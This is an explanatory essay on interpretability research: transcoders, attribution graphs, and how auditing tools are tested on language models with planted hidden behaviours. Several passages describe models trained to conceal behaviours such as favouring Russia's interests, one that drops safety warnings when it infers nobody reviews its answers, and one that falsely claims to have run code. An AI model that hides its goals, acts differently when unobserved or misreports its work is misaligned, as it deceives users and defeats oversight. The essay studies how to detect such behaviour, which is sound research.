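In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued against using surrogates to explain black-box models. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten describes a decision the original didn't make. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that it depended on race, but Rudin objected that it might instead use age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A rule list short enough to memorize, using age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin recommended using readable models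 for high-stakes decisions, and doubted that they are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued for using a separate explainer, because many of the best classifiers are not readable and an explainer that works on any model lets developers choose the most accurate model and replace it later. Craven and Shavlik's results support them on accuracy, since the C4.5 trees were 3 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks. But those trees were built with 1990s programs, and better programs might have closed some of the gap.

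Surrogates have also helped people find bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 people. Ten trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The two sides partly have different uses in mind. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate some wrong explanations, because they can test each one on the original model. A person refused bail or a loan needs the reason for that one decision. Checking that the surrogate gives the same answer in their case is easy, but it can reach the same answer for a different reason. One compromise, for tasks where a small tree is accurate enough, is to let a tree extracted by a method such as Trepan make the decisions. The tree's explanation is then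 true of the model in use, so its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Nobody has a readable tree that can replace a large language model, so auditors of those models can't use this approach.

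## Testing sparse replacements for a language model's layers

A transcoder stands in for the MLP of one layer, so researchers can replace every MLP in a language model with a transcoder and check each one's output against the original's. A decision tree doesn't allow this step-by-step comparison because its tests don't correspond to the network's layers. Comparing outputs at each layer rules out many wrong accounts of the computation, but a transcoder can match every output in its training data and still work differently from the original MLP.

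### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder takes the list x that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

ŷ = W_dec · a

W_enc turns x into one number for each of thousands of features, and JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. Each remaining feature adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the prediction ŷ. Training reduces the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a sparsity penalty on active features.

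A sparse autoencoder uses arithmetic similar to a transcoder's, but to rebuild the activations it reads. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that faithfulness matters more with transcoders. An autoencoder that rebuilds the activations from understandable features validly describes what they contain, whether or not the model computes with those features. A transcoder also implies something about how the layer computes its output from its input, and that implication can be wrong even when the transcoder's predictions are accurate.

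Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer k up to and including ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

Models often strengthen the same signal over many layers. In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it left out the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the per-layer version showed. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter diagram is missing a real step.

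The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, had an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its error terms

A full replacement model uses the transcoders' predictions in place of the MLP outputs at every layer and leaves the attention layers running as usual. Errors can build up because each transcoder receives activations that earlier errors have already shifted, and it was not trained on such activations. In the 18-layer model, the full replacement's top token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably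 higher.

They therefore did most of their analysis on a local replacement model, built separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record each transcoder's error e = y − ŷ, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at their recorded values. The local replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

This match is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term adds 2. If the transcoder predicted 0 for everything, the error term would add 5, and the match would still be exact.

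The errors limit what researchers can learn from an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence each other and the answer on one prompt. Error terms are nodes with outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a trace back from the answer stops when it reaches one. On one short prompt, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. On a scrambled request for password-stealing software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so researchers could not tell from the graph what had led the model to refuse.

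High agreement between a replacement and its original doesn't show that a particular circuit matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen-3 models extract facts from conversations, decide whether to update a memory store, and answer from it. The replacement for the smallest model agreed with the original's top token 98.7% of the time. But removing the ten main features of the circuits for extracting facts and for answering had an effect not detectably different from removing random features. Only the circuit for updating the store passed this test.

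### What Anthropic's intervention tests found

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph suggested. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

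In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers switched off the features in each graph one at a time and measured how later features responded. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a token. All three features belong to the transcoder, which computes their values from the original model's activations. With attention frozen, the transcoder's weights largely determine how much reducing A changes B, so B falls almost automatically. The responses of C and the token provide a more useful test of the graph, because those effects have to pass through the original model's MLPs.

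Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement and the original model and compared how activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even the best rescaling would leave 36% of the squared change unexplained (1 − 0.8²). The differences grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes became especially unreliable with larger transcoders. A graph may therefore show a feature's effects correctly for a layer or two but be wrong about its effects much later.

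The case studies are weaker tests than they appear, because the researchers usually changed several related features together, tried a range of layers, and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the answer changed. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information between positions. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

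### A transcoder that memorizes its training data

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong within a single layer. The original takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Applied to a list of numbers, ReLU keeps the positive ones and turns the negative ones into zero, so each output depends only on the input in the same position. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned features that almost exactly matched this position-by-position computation.

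Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0). The transcoder developed a feature for that list:

output = p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p·x = 3, so the ReLU returns 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), which is correct. If the first input is lowered to 0.9, p·x falls to 2.9, the ReLU returns 0.9, and the first three outputs all fall to 0.9. The original changes only the first output, giving (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …, 0).

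The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than the three that would otherwise handle p. The feature appears when the list repeats often enough and the penalty is strong enough, and its strength depends on the product of repetition frequency and penalty strength. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. A model may have memorized some of them, and a feature for a whole memorized passage would be accurate. In the toy model, however, the transcoder memorized something the original model had not.

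Olah describes the note as preliminary. The problem is also limited because every transcoder has to match the original model at its own layer, which leaves much less room for a different method than matching only the final answer would. Two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be using the same algorithm.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The faulty transcoder gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes. A layer's Jacobian records these responses in a table, where each entry is the change in one output per unit of change in one input. For the first three positions at p, the tables are:

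| | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing a full table for every token of a large model would cost too much, but the same penalty can be estimated by multiplying both tables by a random list v and comparing the results:

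‖J_original · v − J_transcoder · v‖²

If v is (1, 1, 1), the original gives (1, 1, 1) and the transcoder gives (3, 3, 3), for a squared difference of 12. If v is (1, 1, −1), the original gives (1, 1, −1) and the transcoder gives (1, 1, 1), for a squared difference of 4. The average squared difference over all eight combinations of 1 and −1 is 6, the same as the full penalty.

In Olah's example, adding this term removed the memorized feature, but the features for the three repeated positions stayed slightly distorted. A transcoder could also exploit the training objective by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. These would change the slopes while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

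In a real model, a perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's may not be desirable. Models probably store more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons that other features also use. If one feature uses ten neurons, the layer's Jacobian contains one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for whatever else the neurons represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would copy side effects of this sharing. The method also compares slopes only at the training inputs, so it can miss differences in how the transcoder and the layer respond to large changes.

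### A two-step computation that looks like one

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, by leaving out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where every input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

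e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If d changes to 1, g and i both fall to 0, so the second layer depends on the first layer's results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features. Four each activated for one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false.

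The transcoder had become a lookup table that connects the inputs to e, f, g and h, and separately connects them directly to i. In the original network, setting e to 0 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) makes i fall from 1 to 0. In the replacement, i should stay at 1 because no active feature takes e as input. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn the second step, from e, f, g and h to i, because their features can write only to their own layer, not directly to a later one.

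### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

In Ameisen and colleagues' training loss, the penalty for one feature is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is its activation, ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises steeply at first, then levels off near 1.

If two features each write to one layer, with c‖W‖a equal to 1 for both, the penalty is tanh(1)λ = 0.76λ per feature, or 1.52λ in total. A single feature that writes just as strongly to both layers has a concatenated decoder vector √2 times as long, so its penalty is tanh(1.41)λ = 0.89λ. Making an active feature write to another layer therefore adds less penalty than activating a second feature, which favors moving later steps into early features. Some transcoders instead fix the number of active features and don't penalize decoder length, so writing to more layers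 adds no penalty.

One proposed remedy is to add the lengths of the decoder vectors separately. In the example, this would raise the penalty on the shared feature only to tanh(2)λ = 0.96λ, still well below 1.52λ. A researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

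Nobody knows the true circuits in large language models, so the evidence from these models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together on the same model had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance probably came from the cross-layer design. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the model's top token came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders the influence built up steadily across layers. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences between them may have contributed. The large influence of early features may also be accurate, because a diagram of the features' influence looks the same whether a signal really persists from the first layer to the tenth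 or the transcoder bypasses the layers between.

The two designs can also support different conclusions about the same answer. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". The per-layer diagram shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer diagram connects the answer mostly to features for individual early tokens, as if the model had memorized the text. Steering two of the per-layer features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This suggests that Gemma responds to a general verb feature, but it doesn't show how much that feature normally contributes to the memorized answer. The intermediate steps might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

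Critics of the toy model argued that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. An easy test is to set a = 0.5 and the other inputs to −1, 1 and −1. The original then gives e = 0.5, g = 1 and i = 0.5, but a table learned from inputs of 1 and −1 might not. The researchers agreed that such tests would be useful but replied that two methods can give the same outputs for every input and still compute them differently. Another critic correctly pointed out that a single layer could compute this function faithfully, but the network in question used two.

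The critics' standard may be enough for predicting a model's answers, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model calculated an answer or remembered it needs the intermediate steps. However, the toy model has only 16 inputs, so a complete lookup table is unusually easy to learn.

### The original's own neurons as a replacement

Researchers turned to transcoders partly because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons can describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could also make a better layer replacement than transcoders.

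They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP for each token, around 50, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this worked badly by itself. They then trained one matrix to correct the pruned output:

ŷ = W_recon · y_pruned

With this correction, the replacement's KL divergence from the original fell below that of the transcoders, although its reconstruction error remained much higher. The pattern held across several models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little to do with the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours their replacement, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence, which the usual transcoder loss does not include. The pruned model may also work differently from the original despite its low KL divergence, since the new matrix may compensate for missing neurons.

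Their other results give a stronger reason to trust features that resemble neurons. In the 13 transcoders they examined, some features closely matched a single neuron in what activated them and what they wrote. These neuron features often produced around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was about 0.3. It was almost the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the others. All three figures are lower than the similarity between the faulty table in Olah's toy model and the correct one, which is 0.58.

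They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted a feature in one as shared if the other had a close match.

| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Shared features that match a neuron | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

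About 98% of the features in the largest transcoder had no close match in a second transcoder trained with a different random seed. A diagram built from these features may therefore depend on the seed as much as on the model.

Transcoder features still picked out two-word phrases that single neurons did not. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. It is unclear whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each phrase. The study covers slopes rather than larger interventions. Its results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary, but features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, which fits the worry about shortcuts.

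### Sparse models joined to dense ones by bridges

Another approach is to train a whole second model that is easier to read. For the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits (the parts of the model needed for the task) were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models of similar ability.

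A circuit from a separate model doesn't explain an existing one, so Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected them with bridges. Before each attention part and each MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Besides ordinary next-token prediction, the training has three aims:

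1. Each translation should match the activations in the other model.
2. If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model takes over, the final probabilities should match the dense original's.
3. The same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense one takes over.

This is more demanding than comparing two complete models, because the halves have to work together wherever the switch occurs. But each mixture in training switches only once, so training covers only a few of the 2⁸ = 256 mixtures that a four-layer model's eight attention and MLP parts allow.

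The bridges can also be used to translate an intervention on the sparse model into one on the dense model. Gao and colleagues found an activation in the sparse model that differed between single and double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that began with a double quote, calculated the change that would move the sparse model's activation to its value for a single quote, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a similar but weaker effect.

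These results are promising, but they cover only two hand-picked features in a four-layer model. They show that the dense model responds to the translated direction, but not that it follows the rest of the sparse circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits differ from what the sparse models compute. An auditor would therefore have to check the circuit against the sparse model and the sparse model against the original.

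One circuit had better support because it led to a correct prediction about unusual inputs. A sparse model determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, but this doesn't show that they use the same method, because other ways of counting might also fail on long lists.

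The main obstacle to using sparse models more widely is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest bridging a large model to a sparse one only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

### The order of checks

Testing the full replacement first, without error terms, makes sense because it takes little compute and can rule out a bad replacement early. The tester should report KL divergence and top-1 agreement on the kinds of prompt under investigation, along with the share of influence that comes from error nodes. Comparing the transcoders with a baseline of pruned neurons and a trained correction shows whether the transcoders add anything, just as a model with random weights serves as a baseline for a probe.

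Next, the tester should make the same change in both the replacement and the original, then follow its effects over several layers. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where someone has intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can draw attribution graphs and set features to chosen values in models that already have transcoders. The tester should choose the layer and strength of the change before seeing the results, compare its effects with those of changing random features, and leave out direct links that the transcoder's weights almost guarantee.

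The third check uses altered inputs, especially small changes to text that the transcoder probably saw many times in training. For example, the tester could replace one verb in a memorized licence and see whether the outputs of the original and replacement models change in the same way. The test must not reuse error terms recorded on the original text, because they would be wrong for the altered text.

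Finally, the tester should compare replacements trained in different ways. Two cross-layer transcoders with the same penalty may take the same shortcut, so different starting values are not enough. The comparison should include a per-layer transcoder and, if possible, different training text. The toy models show why no single check is sufficient:

| Check | Absolute-value transcoder | Logic transcoder |
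|---|---|---|
| Full replacement on the training inputs | Looks accurate | Perfect on all 16 inputs |
| Same change to an internal value | No intermediate step to change | Should fail when e is set to 0 |
| Altered inputs | Fails when one input falls to 0.9 | Needs inputs other than 1 and −1 |
| Differently trained replacement | The memorized feature disappears without the repeated list | A per-layer transcoder shows the missing step |

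When two replacements disagree, the tester has to experiment on the original model to find out which is right. If a per-layer transcoder shows an intermediate step that a cross-layer transcoder skips, the tester removes that step's signal from the original model, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the answer changes.

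## Calibrating an instrument on models with known answers

Experiments on the original model can settle one disagreement at a time, but someone choosing an instrument needs to know how often it is right. Researchers measure this by running the instrument on models for which they already know the right answer. Some are ordinary language models with a behaviour trained into them, and others are small networks built to follow chosen steps.

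### Planted behaviours in AuditBench

Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model to conceal its behaviour, either by having it imitate answers with the confessions removed or by using KTO, a method that also penalizes confessions. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

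To compare auditing tools, the researchers had an AI agent chat with each model, with or without one extra tool, and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. The best tool uses a helper model to write many openings of raw text, which the audited model then continues.

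That tool works only with text. The five tools that read or edit activations did worse, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained on documents and then on cleaned-up answers, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One of the five, which steers the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often claimed misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. This is an example of disturbance, because the agent was investigating a change that the tool had made to the model.

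The score counts only correct guesses, so nine wrong ones don't lower it. Since every audited model also has a planted behaviour, the score can't provide a false-alarm rate. Someone who knew the list and named ten of the 14 behaviours at random would succeed 71% of the time without looking at the model. The agent doesn't get the list, but an instrument trained on similar behaviours may have learned part of it. A guess marked wrong may also be true, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had.

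### Networks with known steps

AuditBench provides the right description of a behaviour but not the steps that produce it. Researchers can know the steps if they write them themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, an MLP outputs 1 for each x and 0 for every other token, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages these values up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A correct circuit diagram of this network must show these two steps in order.

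Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place in the activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers that follow known steps but have more natural weights. During training, they copied an internal variable from one input's run into another's, in both the compiled network and the new one, and penalized the new one if the two networks' outputs differed. For example, copying the marks from x, x, x, x into the run above should change both networks' outputs to 1, 1, 1, 1. They also replaced the activations of parts that have no role in the program, and penalized any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, those parts still influenced the answers.

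InterpBench tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between a model's parts, and the AUC measures how reliably connections from the true circuit rank above the others. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time to see which matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods.

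The right answer is slightly uncertain even for these models. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero, instead of copying values from another input, some outputs changed. In one model, zeroing the median part outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but the outputs could also have changed because zeroing can push a model into states it never normally reaches.

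A method's rank can also change from one test model to another. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. On that model, the best method scored 0.81 and random rankings averaged 0.44. Measuring the effect of each connection directly scored only 0.28, although it did best on GPT-2 for the same task. GPT-2's true circuit is not known, so the researchers could measure only how well the circuit each method found reproduced the model's behaviour. They also used fewer examples for the direct method because it is slow.

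In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench models to test AI agents that explain already-identified circuits. The best results were 79% for classifying the role of each part and 83% for describing the overall task. They also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It ran an intervention in 15 cases and relied on observation alone in 12. In the other four, it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it described the task correctly as often as the researchers' own agent, which tests its hypotheses by intervention.

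Those four cases are examples of substitution, which a score based on right answers can't detect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may remember a published analysis of a well-known circuit. Khan and colleagues left out the sentences about Mary and John for that reason.

### The minimum set of controls

Suppose researchers give a model the habit of adding spelling mistakes, then apply an instrument meant to report the model's habits. They need five controls to interpret what the instrument reports.

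| Control | Warning sign | Failure exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before planting | Its outputs change when the instrument is on | Disturbance |
| | The instrument reports the spelling habit anyway | Substitution |
| The model with the planted change | The habit disappears when the instrument is on | Disturbance |
| | The report misses the change or gives the wrong steps | Mismatch |
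| The same model with the change reversed | The report stays the same | Substitution |
| A sham instrument | The sham reports the habit equally often | Substitution |
| A reader given only the text | The reader does equally well | Substitution |

An instrument that misses a planted habit may be unfaithful to the model's computation, or it may not cover that kind of habit. Wrong steps in its report are clearer evidence of unfaithfulness, but researchers can recognize them only if they planted the steps as well as the behaviour, as in a compiled network.

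If the habit was trained into its own adapter, switching that adapter off only restores the original model, which the tester has already checked. Gradually reducing the adapter's strength is more useful. If the habit becomes rare at half strength but the instrument reports it as often as at full strength, the instrument may be detecting some other effect of the fine-tuning.

Training a habit away may leave the old computation in place, so a cleaner comparison uses two models with similar fine-tuning, only one of which learns the habit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five such pairs in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. In one pair, the first model stops warning users about obvious dangers if the system prompt implies that nobody will review its answers, while the second always warns them.

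One instrument trains a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and measures how well the model picks it up. It was tested on five pairs of models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and a partner that did not. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the paired models. Training 5% of the parameters made the model with the hidden behaviour show it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. Training too few parameters taught neither model the behaviour, and training too many removed the difference between them. A tester should therefore choose the share using one set of models with planted behaviours and measure the instrument's accuracy on another.

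The appropriate sham depends on the instrument. For an introspection adapter, the tester can train a second adapter on the same models but shuffle the descriptions, so that each model is paired with a description of another model's habit. This sham adapter learns which habits are on the list and how to word a report of one, but not how to match a habit to a model.

The text-only reader should be the strongest available and should have the same prompts, answers and number of guesses as the instrument's user. In AuditBench, activation tools improved on plain chat for some models, but the best text-only tools outperformed every activation tool. *Pando* (2026) addresses this problem in the test's design by planting a decision rule in its models and using a task in which the transcript alone does not reveal the rule.

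### A constructed example of alarm rates

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs an instrument on 100 models with a planted problem and 100 without it, and shows a reader only the same models' prompts and answers.

| | Correct alarms, 100 changed models | False alarms, 100 unchanged models |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 80 | 5 |
| Text-only reader | 60 | 5 |

The false-alarm rates are equal, so the correct alarms can be compared directly:

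80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

This difference is the instrument's own contribution. It is a net figure, so the tester should also publish the results for each model. If the difference is 20 models, using the instrument and the reader together finds 20 more than the reader alone when the instrument catches everything the reader does, and 40 more when it misses 20 that the reader catches.

Half of the models in the test have the problem, but in real use the share may be far lower. Suppose 1% of 10,000 real models have it:

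- Models with the problem: 100, of which 80% trigger an alarm, giving 80 correct alarms.
- Models without it: 9,900, of which 5% trigger an alarm, giving 495 false alarms.
- Share of alarms that are true: 80 / (80 + 495) = 80 / 575 = 13.9%.

About 14% of alarms are true, so most flagged models are false positives. For the text-only reader, 10.8% are true (60 of 555).

The 14% share of true alarms is uncertain. With five false alarms in 100 unchanged models, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The share of true alarms could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 33%, even if the 80% detection rate is exact. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 80 / 9,900, or 0.8%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 370 unchanged models with no false alarms. People who build test sets mostly put their effort into planted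 models, but the unchanged ones matter more here.

The instrument may still be worth using. The 575 flagged models are less than 6% of the total, and an auditor who examines them can expect them to include 80 of the 100 bad ones. Acting on an alarm without first examining the flagged model would be a mistake.

### Why success on planted behaviours may not carry over

The calculation assumes that the instrument detects real problems as often as planted ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to detect, partly because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a limitation of their models. A concerning behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may involve more diffuse changes.

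*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of interpretability tools also depend on how the behaviour was planted in the model. In AuditBench, the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it prompts them for the kind of text they were trained on. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a future system with a hidden problem would resemble.

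But planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models from Pando, each of which uses a hidden rule to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The training had lowered the models' chat quality to 85.7% of the starting model's, and one that had learned to answer with a single word gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules using direct preference optimization, which restored much of the lost ability.

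The researchers then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. One of them, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely next tokens. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, its success also correlated with MMLU exam scores (0.76). These correlations don't prove that the damage hid the behaviour, because the training method could have affected both the models' abilities and the lens's success. But a poor result on a damaged model may understate how well an instrument works.

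### The case for using them anyway

Researchers rarely know the right answer for an ordinary model, so without planted answers they would have little to measure accuracy against. *Pando* also argues that negative results are informative, because a method that struggles in a simplified and favourable setting is unlikely to work on a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for their small networks.

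An instrument that fails on the test models can be expected to fail on ordinary models only if the test models are easier in every way that matters to it, and some are not. Gupta and colleagues found that their training had left very small gradients, the slopes that some circuit-finding methods rely on. They suspect this is why two of those methods did poorly, so the same methods might do better on ordinary models. A failed control, in which a sham scores as well as the instrument, is stronger evidence against the instrument because testing on more realistic models is unlikely to change the conclusion.

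Wang and colleagues recommend planting behaviours by preference optimization and then blending the result with the starting model:

W = (1 − q) · W_start + q · W_planted

Setting q to 1 leaves the planted model unchanged, and setting it to 0 restores the starting model. For an adapter, this is the same as multiplying its strength s by q. The aim is to lower q enough to restore the model's general abilities while keeping the behaviour common. The researchers advise against routinely mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, a proposed remedy for the traces of narrow fine-tuning, because some models trained that way had worse chat quality.

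They also planted biases that a medical model might pick up from its data, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they made sets of exam cases with and without the relevant feature, so a tester can confirm, for example, that the model responds to the patient's sex and doesn't give everyone that diagnosis.

Other researchers use behaviours that nobody planted. CHIVE establishes the causes of behaviours in ordinary models by editing prompts. Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes generates false claims that it has run code when it can't run any. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on each behaviour. For the false claims about code, this achieved 64%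 of the score from training the whole adapter, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

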